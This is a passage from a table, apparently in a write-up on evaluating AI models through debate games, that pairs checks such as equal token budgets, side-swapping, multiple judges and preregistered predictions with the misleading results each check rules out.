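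| Give the simpler method the same number of tokens | An advantage for debate that voting can match |
| Have each model argue both sides before several unrelated judges | Wins that come from an easier side or a judge's family preference |
| Refit the ranking without each game and each model family | A leader that depends on what the organisers included |
| Keep some models on the old software after an update | A better harness that looks like a better model |
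| Record predictions for a different setting, then test them | A score that describes only its own game |
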